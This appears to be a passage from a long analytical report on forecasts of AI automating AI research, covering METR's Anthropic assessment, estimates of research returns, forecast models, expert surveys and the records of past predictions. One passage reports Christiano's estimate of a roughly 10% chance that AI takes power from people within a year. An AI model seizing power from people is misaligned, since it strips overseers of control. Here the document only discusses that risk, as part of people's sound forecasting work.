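Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Epoch AI did this for image recognition and got 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. For algorithms in general, efficiency rose by 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%. This suggests an r of 4, though Forethought warns that the estimate relies on questionable assumptions.

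Forethought then adjusts these numbers by judgement. Most of them leave out entirely new abilities and the improvements developers make after the main training, and each omission could mean the true r is up to twice as high. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. But researchers also had more computing power every year, which must account for some of the progress. With a fixed stock of chips, the range falls to about 0.5 to 2.

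That range includes values above and below 1, so the same model allows a 32-fold improvement in either 84 days or two and a half years. The adjustments to r are also larger than the gap between most of the measured estimates and 1. The model helps show what the disagreement is about, but it can't resolve it.

A shortage of chips for experiments could hold r down. AI researchers might get around this by running smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, some improvements work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Past progress included gains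 of this kind because training runs kept growing. Davidson still expects the effect on r to be small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

AI researchers also can't produce a new generation of models every week if each model needs months of training. Forethought replies that they could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a two-month run could shrink to 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. Training time would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but the delay could be substantial because the shortest doublings in the table leave only days for training.

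### How much labour does a 1.7-fold acceleration take?

The AI Futures Project published its latest forecast on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration (about 2^0.8) to AI, and the forecast starts from that figure. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4, assuming the same 80% share.

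Speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 takes much more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses to analyse METR's result, shows why. In this model,

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If software used to contribute half of all progress and larger training runs the other half, as in Cotra's calculation, software must improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. With no extra computing power, that takes 4.9 times as much labour. Only 1.7 times as much labour would speed up software progress by 34% and overall progress by 17%.

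If researchers also got twice as much computing power for their experiments as the old trend would have provided, the labour uplift needed falls from 4.9 to 2.8. Tadepalli thinks some increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and estimates that this would bring AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. Even if AI is the reason the extra chips are worth having, an acceleration that depends on them may be harder to keep up, because a company can run out of chips.

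Tadepalli also doubts the reports of very high uplift. In an earlier calculation, Tadepalli used a sevenfold increase in researchers' speed to explain most of Anthropic's acceleration. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that such an increase would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. By the same formulas, those answers imply that they work only about 1.3 times faster.

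The comparison slightly understates how much AI helps. OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to use its best models instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the answers leave out GPT-5.2's own contribution. But that contribution would have to be enormous to close the gap between 1.3 and 7.

### Six ways to extrapolate

Lifland and colleagues use several methods to forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team.

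| Method | Main assumption | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI progress continues at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Claude's share of Anthropic's research keeps growing on trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
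| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI can improve itself explosively on fixed chips | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The extrapolation of research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, does not need a feedback loop. It continues the recent rate of progress, which is above the historical rate, and gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on how it accounts for uncertainty about the inputs. It requires a scale for taste, but nobody has a direct test for it.

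The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses labour uplift to forecast when AI will automate coding. It subtracts 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, and estimates how long the remainder takes to double. The result depends heavily on the starting point and on how much uplift counts as full automation. Suppose the uplift is 12, as Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026, and the remainder of 11 doubles every four months. The uplift would reach 100 in about 13 months and 1,000 in 26. Starting from Kwa's estimate of 2.5, it would take two years to reach 100.

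Automation seems to be rising very steeply. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and about 26% in August, so the odds that it led a given piece of work rose at least 35-fold in six months. If the odds kept rising at that rate, Claude would lead 99% of the work by about June 2027. But leading the work falls short of full autonomy, and Claude's share of fully autonomous research was still zero in August, so there is no trend in full autonomy to extrapolate.

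The capabilities index gives two dates because nobody knows how much AI was already helping a year ago. If staff have reported their uplift accurately, the date is December 2027. If AI hardly helped a year ago and all the speedup came afterwards, its help must have grown faster, and the date is July. Someone who doubts the older reports of uplift but accepts METR's recent estimate should therefore expect SAR sooner.

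In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence is about a year away, but only if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more chips. Estimates of r were supposed to show whether it can.

The most elaborate method uses the group's own simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how it moves from automated coding to automated research taste and then to an intelligence explosion. Because the inputs are uncertain, the group runs the simulation with many different values. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the median of these runs, SAR arrives in February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because in most of the runs first selected, the speedup grew faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

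Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings from August, fewer than 4% of runs qualified. Keeping only those runs is a reasonable way to update a model, but they may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. In the median run, for instance, AI has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the research papers that Kirgis and colleagues got from Claude Opus 4.8, though Anthropic's unreleased models may have better judgement. Lifland and colleagues also investigated why their model had been so wrong, but reached no strong conclusions.

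Their final forecasts are judgements that draw on all of these methods. The forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. They must therefore think TED-AI would quite likely follow SAR within months.

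The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use METR's assessment or other figures from Anthropic. The update names METR's assessment as its biggest influence. An error in that assessment would affect several of the dates.

METR's assessment covers how fast AI is taking over AI research. Tadepalli notes that it is no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI, which depends on whether AI that excels at AI research could quickly learn law, medicine or management, where good data may be scarce and mistakes harder to detect. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but takes no firm position. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually have this step in mind, so METR's result gives them little reason to change their view.

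### Is AI research like proving theorems?

Patel reached a similar conclusion about AI research by a different route. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. Patel expected it to then match the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

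Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. Patel attributes much of this to the models' great persistence and unusual ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and says most AI research rewards the same strengths. Deep learning has needed little new theory in 15 years. Researchers have advanced it largely by trying methods and keeping the ones that work.

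Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because several researchers had already seen the promise of attention, its central mechanism. On this view, a tireless AI system that could draw on the whole literature might have found the right combination of ideas sooner.

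Toby Ord accepts that AI is beginning to automate proof, but objects that mathematics also involves posing important questions and opening up new fields. He sees very little evidence that AI can do either. Patel replies that AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the transformer looks like an obvious combination only to someone who already knows which ideas to combine. Twenty promising ideas can form 1,140 groups of three. A persistent system can test them all if each group takes an hour of chip time, but it has to choose among them if each takes a large training run. Much of AI research may be closer to Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, where each trial took a lot of chip time, than to the search for a proof.

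The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts the forecasters' claim about engineering but draws a different conclusion. Lambert expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at engineering across large numbers of chips, which will make experiments far easier, but doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature. As writing software becomes easy, good ideas become more valuable relative to good execution. If Lambert is right, progress in AI research will be limited by good ideas rather than by engineering.

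Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees with the sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how productive they are at work. Patel also says that people who think GPT-6 could already automate all office jobs are badly mistaken. The forecast therefore depends on AI researchers, human or artificial, solving this problem first. A system that can't learn on the job might still invent one that can, provided it can check whether its solutions work.

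### Is the feedback strong enough?

Naam (2026) makes the most detailed case against a sudden take-off. *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would keep accelerating on its own. Naam estimates that the feedback loop, in which AI improvements lead to further improvements, would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each improvement now leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. At a fifth, a gain of 100 would lead to further gains of 20, 4 and so on, for a total of 125.

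Naam argues that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks are, and that large increases in the use of AI produce only small increases in results. Progress also gets harder as it goes on, so maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

Naam argued in an essay in late September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. This weakens Naam's case but not the point about diminishing returns, which it may even support, since Cotra estimates that researchers had to become about ten times as productive to double the pace of progress. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could lead to a different conclusion.

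Google DeepMind's progress also casts doubt on the idea that help from AI determines which developer leads. Tadepalli had stopped counting DeepMind as a leading developer because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have better internal models to help with their research. But DeepMind's new Gemini models closed much of the visible gap in about six months. Its unreleased models may still be behind, so the catch-up is suggestive at most.

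Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between Naam and the AI Futures Project. He considers METR's result strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that.

Davidson describes a loop in which a better model provides more research labour, which increases total research effort, which leads to the next model. The first link now looks much stronger, because labour at Anthropic rose a great deal while the capabilities index rose by about two years' worth of normal progress. The evidence on whether labour can make up for a shortage of computing power has hardly changed. A twofold acceleration rules out the view that extra labour barely helps without more chips, but not the view that chips will limit the speedup to several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that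 it "could still go either way".

Davidson also responds to people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. He argues that if extra labour from AI wasn't the reason, each unit of research effort must be producing more than before, which would strengthen the feedback loop at a different point. This holds unless there was an unusual increase in hiring or in computing power for experiments. Tadepalli attributes the acceleration to such an increase, so Anthropic's spending on experiments is one of the most useful figures it could publish.

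### How much do the dates depend on assumptions?

A simple calculation shows how far the dates can move. Measure the distance to SAR in years of progress at the pace before AI began to help, and start the clock in November 2026. If the pace is now twice the old one and doubles every year, the progress made after t years is

2 × (2^t − 1) ÷ ln 2

The table compares this with a pace that stays constant.

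| Distance to SAR at the old pace | Pace stays at 1.3 times | Pace stays at 2 times | Pace starts at 2 times and doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | May 2028 | November 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 years | December 2029 | November 2028 | February 2028 |
| 8 years | January 2033 | November 2030 | October 2028 |

All the accelerations in the table are compatible with METR's findings, and nobody has measured the distance left to full autonomy. Raising the estimate of that distance from two to eight years of progress at the old pace delays the forecast by only 14 months if the pace keeps doubling, but by more than four and a half years if it stays at 1.3 times the old pace. People who expect the acceleration to compound can therefore be quite confident about 2027 or 2028 without knowing the distance. Cotra notes that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence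 within a year.

The group's own forecasts have shown the same sensitivity. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because of new data from METR, but Kokotajlo had also reduced the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the horizon required to automate coding. At a steady four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would not reach a working year until August 2029, so the mid-2028 median presumably also assumes that doublings will get shorter. By August, Lifland and colleagues listed this as a major weakness of forecasts based on time horizons. People disagree strongly about how much the doublings will shorten, and it isn't clear that any finite horizon would amount to full automation.

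Modest differences in probability can also produce very different forecast dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both agree that this is not a huge difference, yet Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The dates can be this far apart because progress may continue at roughly its ordinary pace if the explosion doesn't happen soon.

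Mowshowitz is closer to Kokotajlo but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless someone tries to slow development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. His view seems more defensible than treating 2027 as the expected date, because the methods that give 2027 depend heavily on one assessment of one company.

### Do these models forecast speed?

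These methods predict when AI will be able to do certain research, or how quickly AI will improve, but not how many times faster than a person an AI system will work. Even SAR could arrive with AI researchers that work at human speed.

In Forethought's model, gains in efficiency increase the number of copies, not their speed. The 2025 copies in its example write about ten words a second, which is Dean's figure for human thought. Forethought also considers the possibility that the first systems able to do all AI research would need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand experts, and each copy, though fully autonomous, would take far longer to finish a task than the people it replaced.

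Fast AI systems could bring full automation closer, provided that experiments didn't hold them up. Tadepalli's figures imply that a researcher who works seven times faster is worth 49 ordinary researchers, because one fast worker avoids the duplication and coordination that slow down a large team. If the same rule held at much higher speeds, which nobody has tested, one AI researcher working 100 times faster than a person would be worth 10,000 researchers working at human speed.

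An intelligence explosion could also produce faster systems. If researchers made a model 32 times more efficient entirely by shrinking it, Erdil's square-root rule suggests that it would write almost six times faster on the same chips. If the original wrote 100 tokens a second, the smaller model would match its ability and write about 570, or 67 times Steinhardt's human rate. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of 30 days, the 32-fold gain would take about ten months from the day AI took over the research. If the company instead used the gain to run 32 times as many copies, each would write no faster than before.

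## How have earlier forecasts fared, and who disagrees now?

These forecasts depend so much on assumptions that they are hard to judge from their methods alone. But enough earlier predictions about AI progress have passed their deadlines that we can compare them with what happened.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because it gives figures for particular months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

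Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 100% means that events kept up with the story and 50% means that they moved half as fast. For example, AI companies in the story reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the pace was roughly 33%. Averaging the results by category gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%, but they thought these two figures were a worse guide.

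The predictions in AI 2027 varied widely in accuracy. When it was written, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 72%. AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, a rise about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error.

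By August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in what they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. They lacked the data to grade the leading Chinese company's computing power. They kept their largest numerical error, which came from a survey showing no rise in public attention to AI, though they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey. Contrary to the story, China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than it described.

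Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues chose the measures, weights and exclusions themselves, so the range of about 60% to 90% is more reliable than any single figure in it. Dividing the months an event takes in the story by the pace gives the months it would take at that pace, and so a date. In the story, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

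| Pace relative to the story | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The table assumes the pace stays the same. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected companies to add chips and staff more slowly in future, and with that adjustment a 65% pace gave dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November, it looked as if they should have adjusted for a faster pace instead. AI's contribution to AI research was far behind the story in August, but METR's later assessment of Anthropic implied it was five months ahead.

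### Dates that moved later, then earlier

In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger system than the Automated Coder of later forecasts, was 2030. The AI Futures Project's model gave December 2028. In December 2025 the group replaced that model with the one described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later. Every update in 2026 moved the dates earlier.

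| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is the most striking, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder. Much of the movement in both directions came from changing views of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. In December 2025, the group moved its dates later, in large part because it had come to expect a smaller speedup. In November 2026, it moved them earlier, mainly because METR reported that the speedup had arrived.

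Large revisions can be consistent with good judgement. If a forecaster changes their mind only in response to new evidence, their current forecast must equal the average of those they might give later. Somebody who gives an event a probability of p should therefore raise it to q or more at most p ÷ q of the time. According to Lifland and colleagues, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which suggests perhaps 20% by the end of 2027. A careful forecaster should go from 20% to more than 50% at most two times in five, so one such jump is unremarkable.

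A long run of revisions in the same direction would be more worrying, since it would mean that the forecasters reacted too slowly each time. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes many of the people who shortened their timelines in November, arguing that they should have made much of the change months earlier. The three revisions in the table all go the same way, but this would happen a quarter of the time if each revision were independent and equally likely to go either way. The group's August models gave a low probability to the acceleration that METR reported in November, which is stronger evidence against the group.

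The ranges around these medians are so wide that the revisions matter less than they seem to. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050. Only Kokotajlo's was narrow, ending in April 2030. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could grow if timelines lengthened, because the probability would then spread over more years. On balance, the revisions look more like learning than instability, but a median that can move by two years in three months is a poor basis for a plan that depends on getting the year right.

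### Steinhardt's picture of 2030

In 2023, Steinhardt measured past rates of AI progress and extended them to 2030 to avoid being surprised by AI. He forecast that models would write at 5 times human speed, which they have already passed, and made several predictions about their abilities.

One earlier forecast was that a 2030 model would probably be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028. AI reached that standard in 2025, and in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. The forecast for 2030 came true about four years early, and few professional mathematicians have proved anything comparable.

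Steinhardt also expected superhuman coding. The port of Bun suggests that AI has reached this level for programs with a clear specification and good tests, though not for deciding what to build.

The third prediction, which Steinhardt called a very rough guess, was that the 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. METR's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, or two working days, in March 2026, and the trends put it at 38 to 92 hours, or about 5 to 11 working days, by early December. Models can therefore probably already work for several days if an even chance of success is enough, but probably not if the work has to succeed 80% of the time. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which would have risen to between 7 and 18 hours on the same trends.

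Steinhardt's description of AI research in 2030 already fits 2026 almost exactly. He predicted that models would run experiments and write up the results on their own, while students and scientists gave direction and judged the output. He was right about what people would still have to do, but this division of work arrived several years sooner than he forecast, even though he used a method meant to prevent underestimates.

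### What company leaders promised

Leaders of AI companies have tended to err the other way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a page on a small independent site, lists 11 well-known predictions. Five had been graded by September, four of them as failures. Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei that AI would soon write 90% of code. The fourth failed prediction came from a scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

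The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet against Paul Christiano that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of how often such forecasters are right. It also gives a prediction that comes true a few months late the same verdict as one that never comes true.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI forecasting, instead measures how late the leaders' predictions were. Todd judges the leaders more favorably, finding them only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. By that rule, a listener should take a leader's current prediction of 2027 to mean 2027 to 2029. It is unclear whether a correction that worked over months also works for a milestone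 several years away.

Some forecasts will be impossible to grade. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether that prediction can be scored, Lee (2026) points out that Benaich did not define AGI. Benaich does grade his predictions each year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

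### Forecasters who expected too little

Todd's main finding is that over the past 18 months, AI progressed faster than nearly everyone outside the AI companies expected. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI was quite possible by 2030.

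| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
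| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The forecast in the last row was the furthest off. It was the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and it was wrong by 28 years. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the median in an earlier survey, from 2023, was 27 years for such a problem and 22 years for theorems good enough for a top journal, so a year of further progress had not brought the predicted date closer. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes a 2025 panel that was more hopeful but deeply divided. The most optimistic quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

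Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd forecast a rate between the old one and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that still fails nearly every task may need only a few more improvements of that size to pass.

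Forecasters have not always underestimated progress, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points and overestimated SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 88% and the best model got 81%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back in 2023 at 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of AI scientists, and concluded that the scientists had got the overall pace "just right". However, an older analysis by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, even in a tournament with prize money.

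Knowing more about AI does not seem to make forecasts much more accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that could be settled by mid-2025. Most people are also overconfident. When Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for 90% confidence ranges, many gave ranges so narrow that on one question at most half of the ranges could turn out to be right.

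### Why one survey gives both 2047 and 2116

Two answers in the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts seem to contradict each other. The group asked some of its 2,778 respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047. It asked others when this would be true of every occupation, and their median was 2116. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

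An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the 69 years between the answers either, because both questions ask what machines could do, not what employers would adopt. The most likely explanation is that people asked about "every task" think of a list of separate problems, while people asked about "every occupation" think of surgeons, priests and plumbers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that earlier surveys had found the same gap. Since the wording changes the answers this much, respondents probably hadn't worked out a forecast.

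The most recent large panel avoids some of this vagueness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In April and May 2026, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

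These dates are often quoted without their condition. Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of them would agree that such a system existed. The median estimate was 80%. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. Multiplying the two estimates gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by around 2057.

Differences in definition explain only part of the gap between 2050 and 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to do AI research, and could exist inside one company long before anyone sells it. But the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI, a higher bar than the panel's AGI, a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039.

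The panel's shorter-range forecasts already seem too conservative. For the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, the experts gave a median of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. METR published its figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The experts also didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, and the public until 2037. The record was 1.5 hours when they began answering, so eight hours was about two and a half doublings away, which would take less than a year and a half even at the old rate of seven months per doubling. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 was closer to the trend, but still later than it implied.

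### Who changed their minds in 2026

The panel answered before the autumn, when opinion among well-known researchers shifted quickly. In late September, Hinton and other winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, published a warning about an intelligence explosion with OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. As Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, they described a scenario in which a year of advances happens in weeks, and estimated that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They also called such an explosion far from certain and said that limited computing power, diminishing returns and long training runs, among other things, could prevent it. Their warning does not support a forecast for any particular year.

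Christiano went further in a November interview by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. He put the risk that AI takes power from people in that time closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano led the US government's AI safety institute and had bet against rapid progress in mathematics, so he does not habitually predict early dates. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Häggström (2026), who was already shortening his timelines, wrote that the interview led him to shorten them further.

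Ordinary researchers are also worried, though this doesn't mean they share these forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

Several prominent people have kept longer timelines. AI Forecast Ledger lists Yann LeCun's prediction that human-level AI is a decade away and Demis Hassabis's prediction of AGI in five to ten years. Neither deadline has passed. Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, told Patel that he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. He thinks there is too little evidence for such a feedback loop to consider it likely in the next three years. Erdil, Naam and Lambert don't dispute that AI is already very capable,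 but they have doubts about what those capabilities will lead to.

### Who is more likely to be biased?

Financial interest explains less than it seems to about who expects full autonomy soon. People who expect it often have money at stake, since a company's value rises if investors believe its products will soon do most work. But Erdil works for an AI developer and expects a long wait. Christiano has joined OpenAI's board and wants AI companies to pause research on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. The September paper, with signatories from three large AI companies, asks for mandatory incident reporting and for ways to pause some of their own work.

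Shared social circles are a more serious problem. The AI Futures Project and Christiano both shortened their forecasts after the same METR report, and Christiano then influenced Häggström, so the three changes of mind may contain little more evidence than one. Kokotajlo was struck in August that three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder agreed, but had chosen the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". Deference to friends can also produce later dates. Kokotajlo assumed slower growth in AI's usefulness to programmers partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought it was slower.

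Doubters have a poor forecasting record, but mainly on problems with checkable answers. Todd recalls that in 2025, for example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called a forecast of the progress AI has since made in mathematics "pure fantasy". Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and two of the best-known failed predictions, Hinton's about radiologists and Altman's about agents in the workforce, were about jobs. Revenue is the exception, because it measures customer demand for AI and has exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*.

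Full autonomy requires AI to solve hard problems and do whole jobs. Doubters have been wrong about the hard problems, and enthusiasts have been wrong about the whole jobs. The panel's experts should probably move their dates earlier because METR's results caught up with them so quickly, but we can't tell from past errors on benchmarks how much earlier. The coming year will be a better test than most. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online video game shop, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

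## What could delay full autonomy if the technology allows it?

An AI system may be able to run a project alone long before anyone lets it. People can also delay the ability itself by putting off the training or research that would produce it. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) gives a median of early 2028 for superintelligence under the same condition. These dates could therefore be too early even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

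To delay full autonomy, a company has to put off training or keep new models out of its research. If it only refuses to sell a finished model, its customers have to wait, but its own researchers can still use the model to build the next one.

### Models that companies have held back

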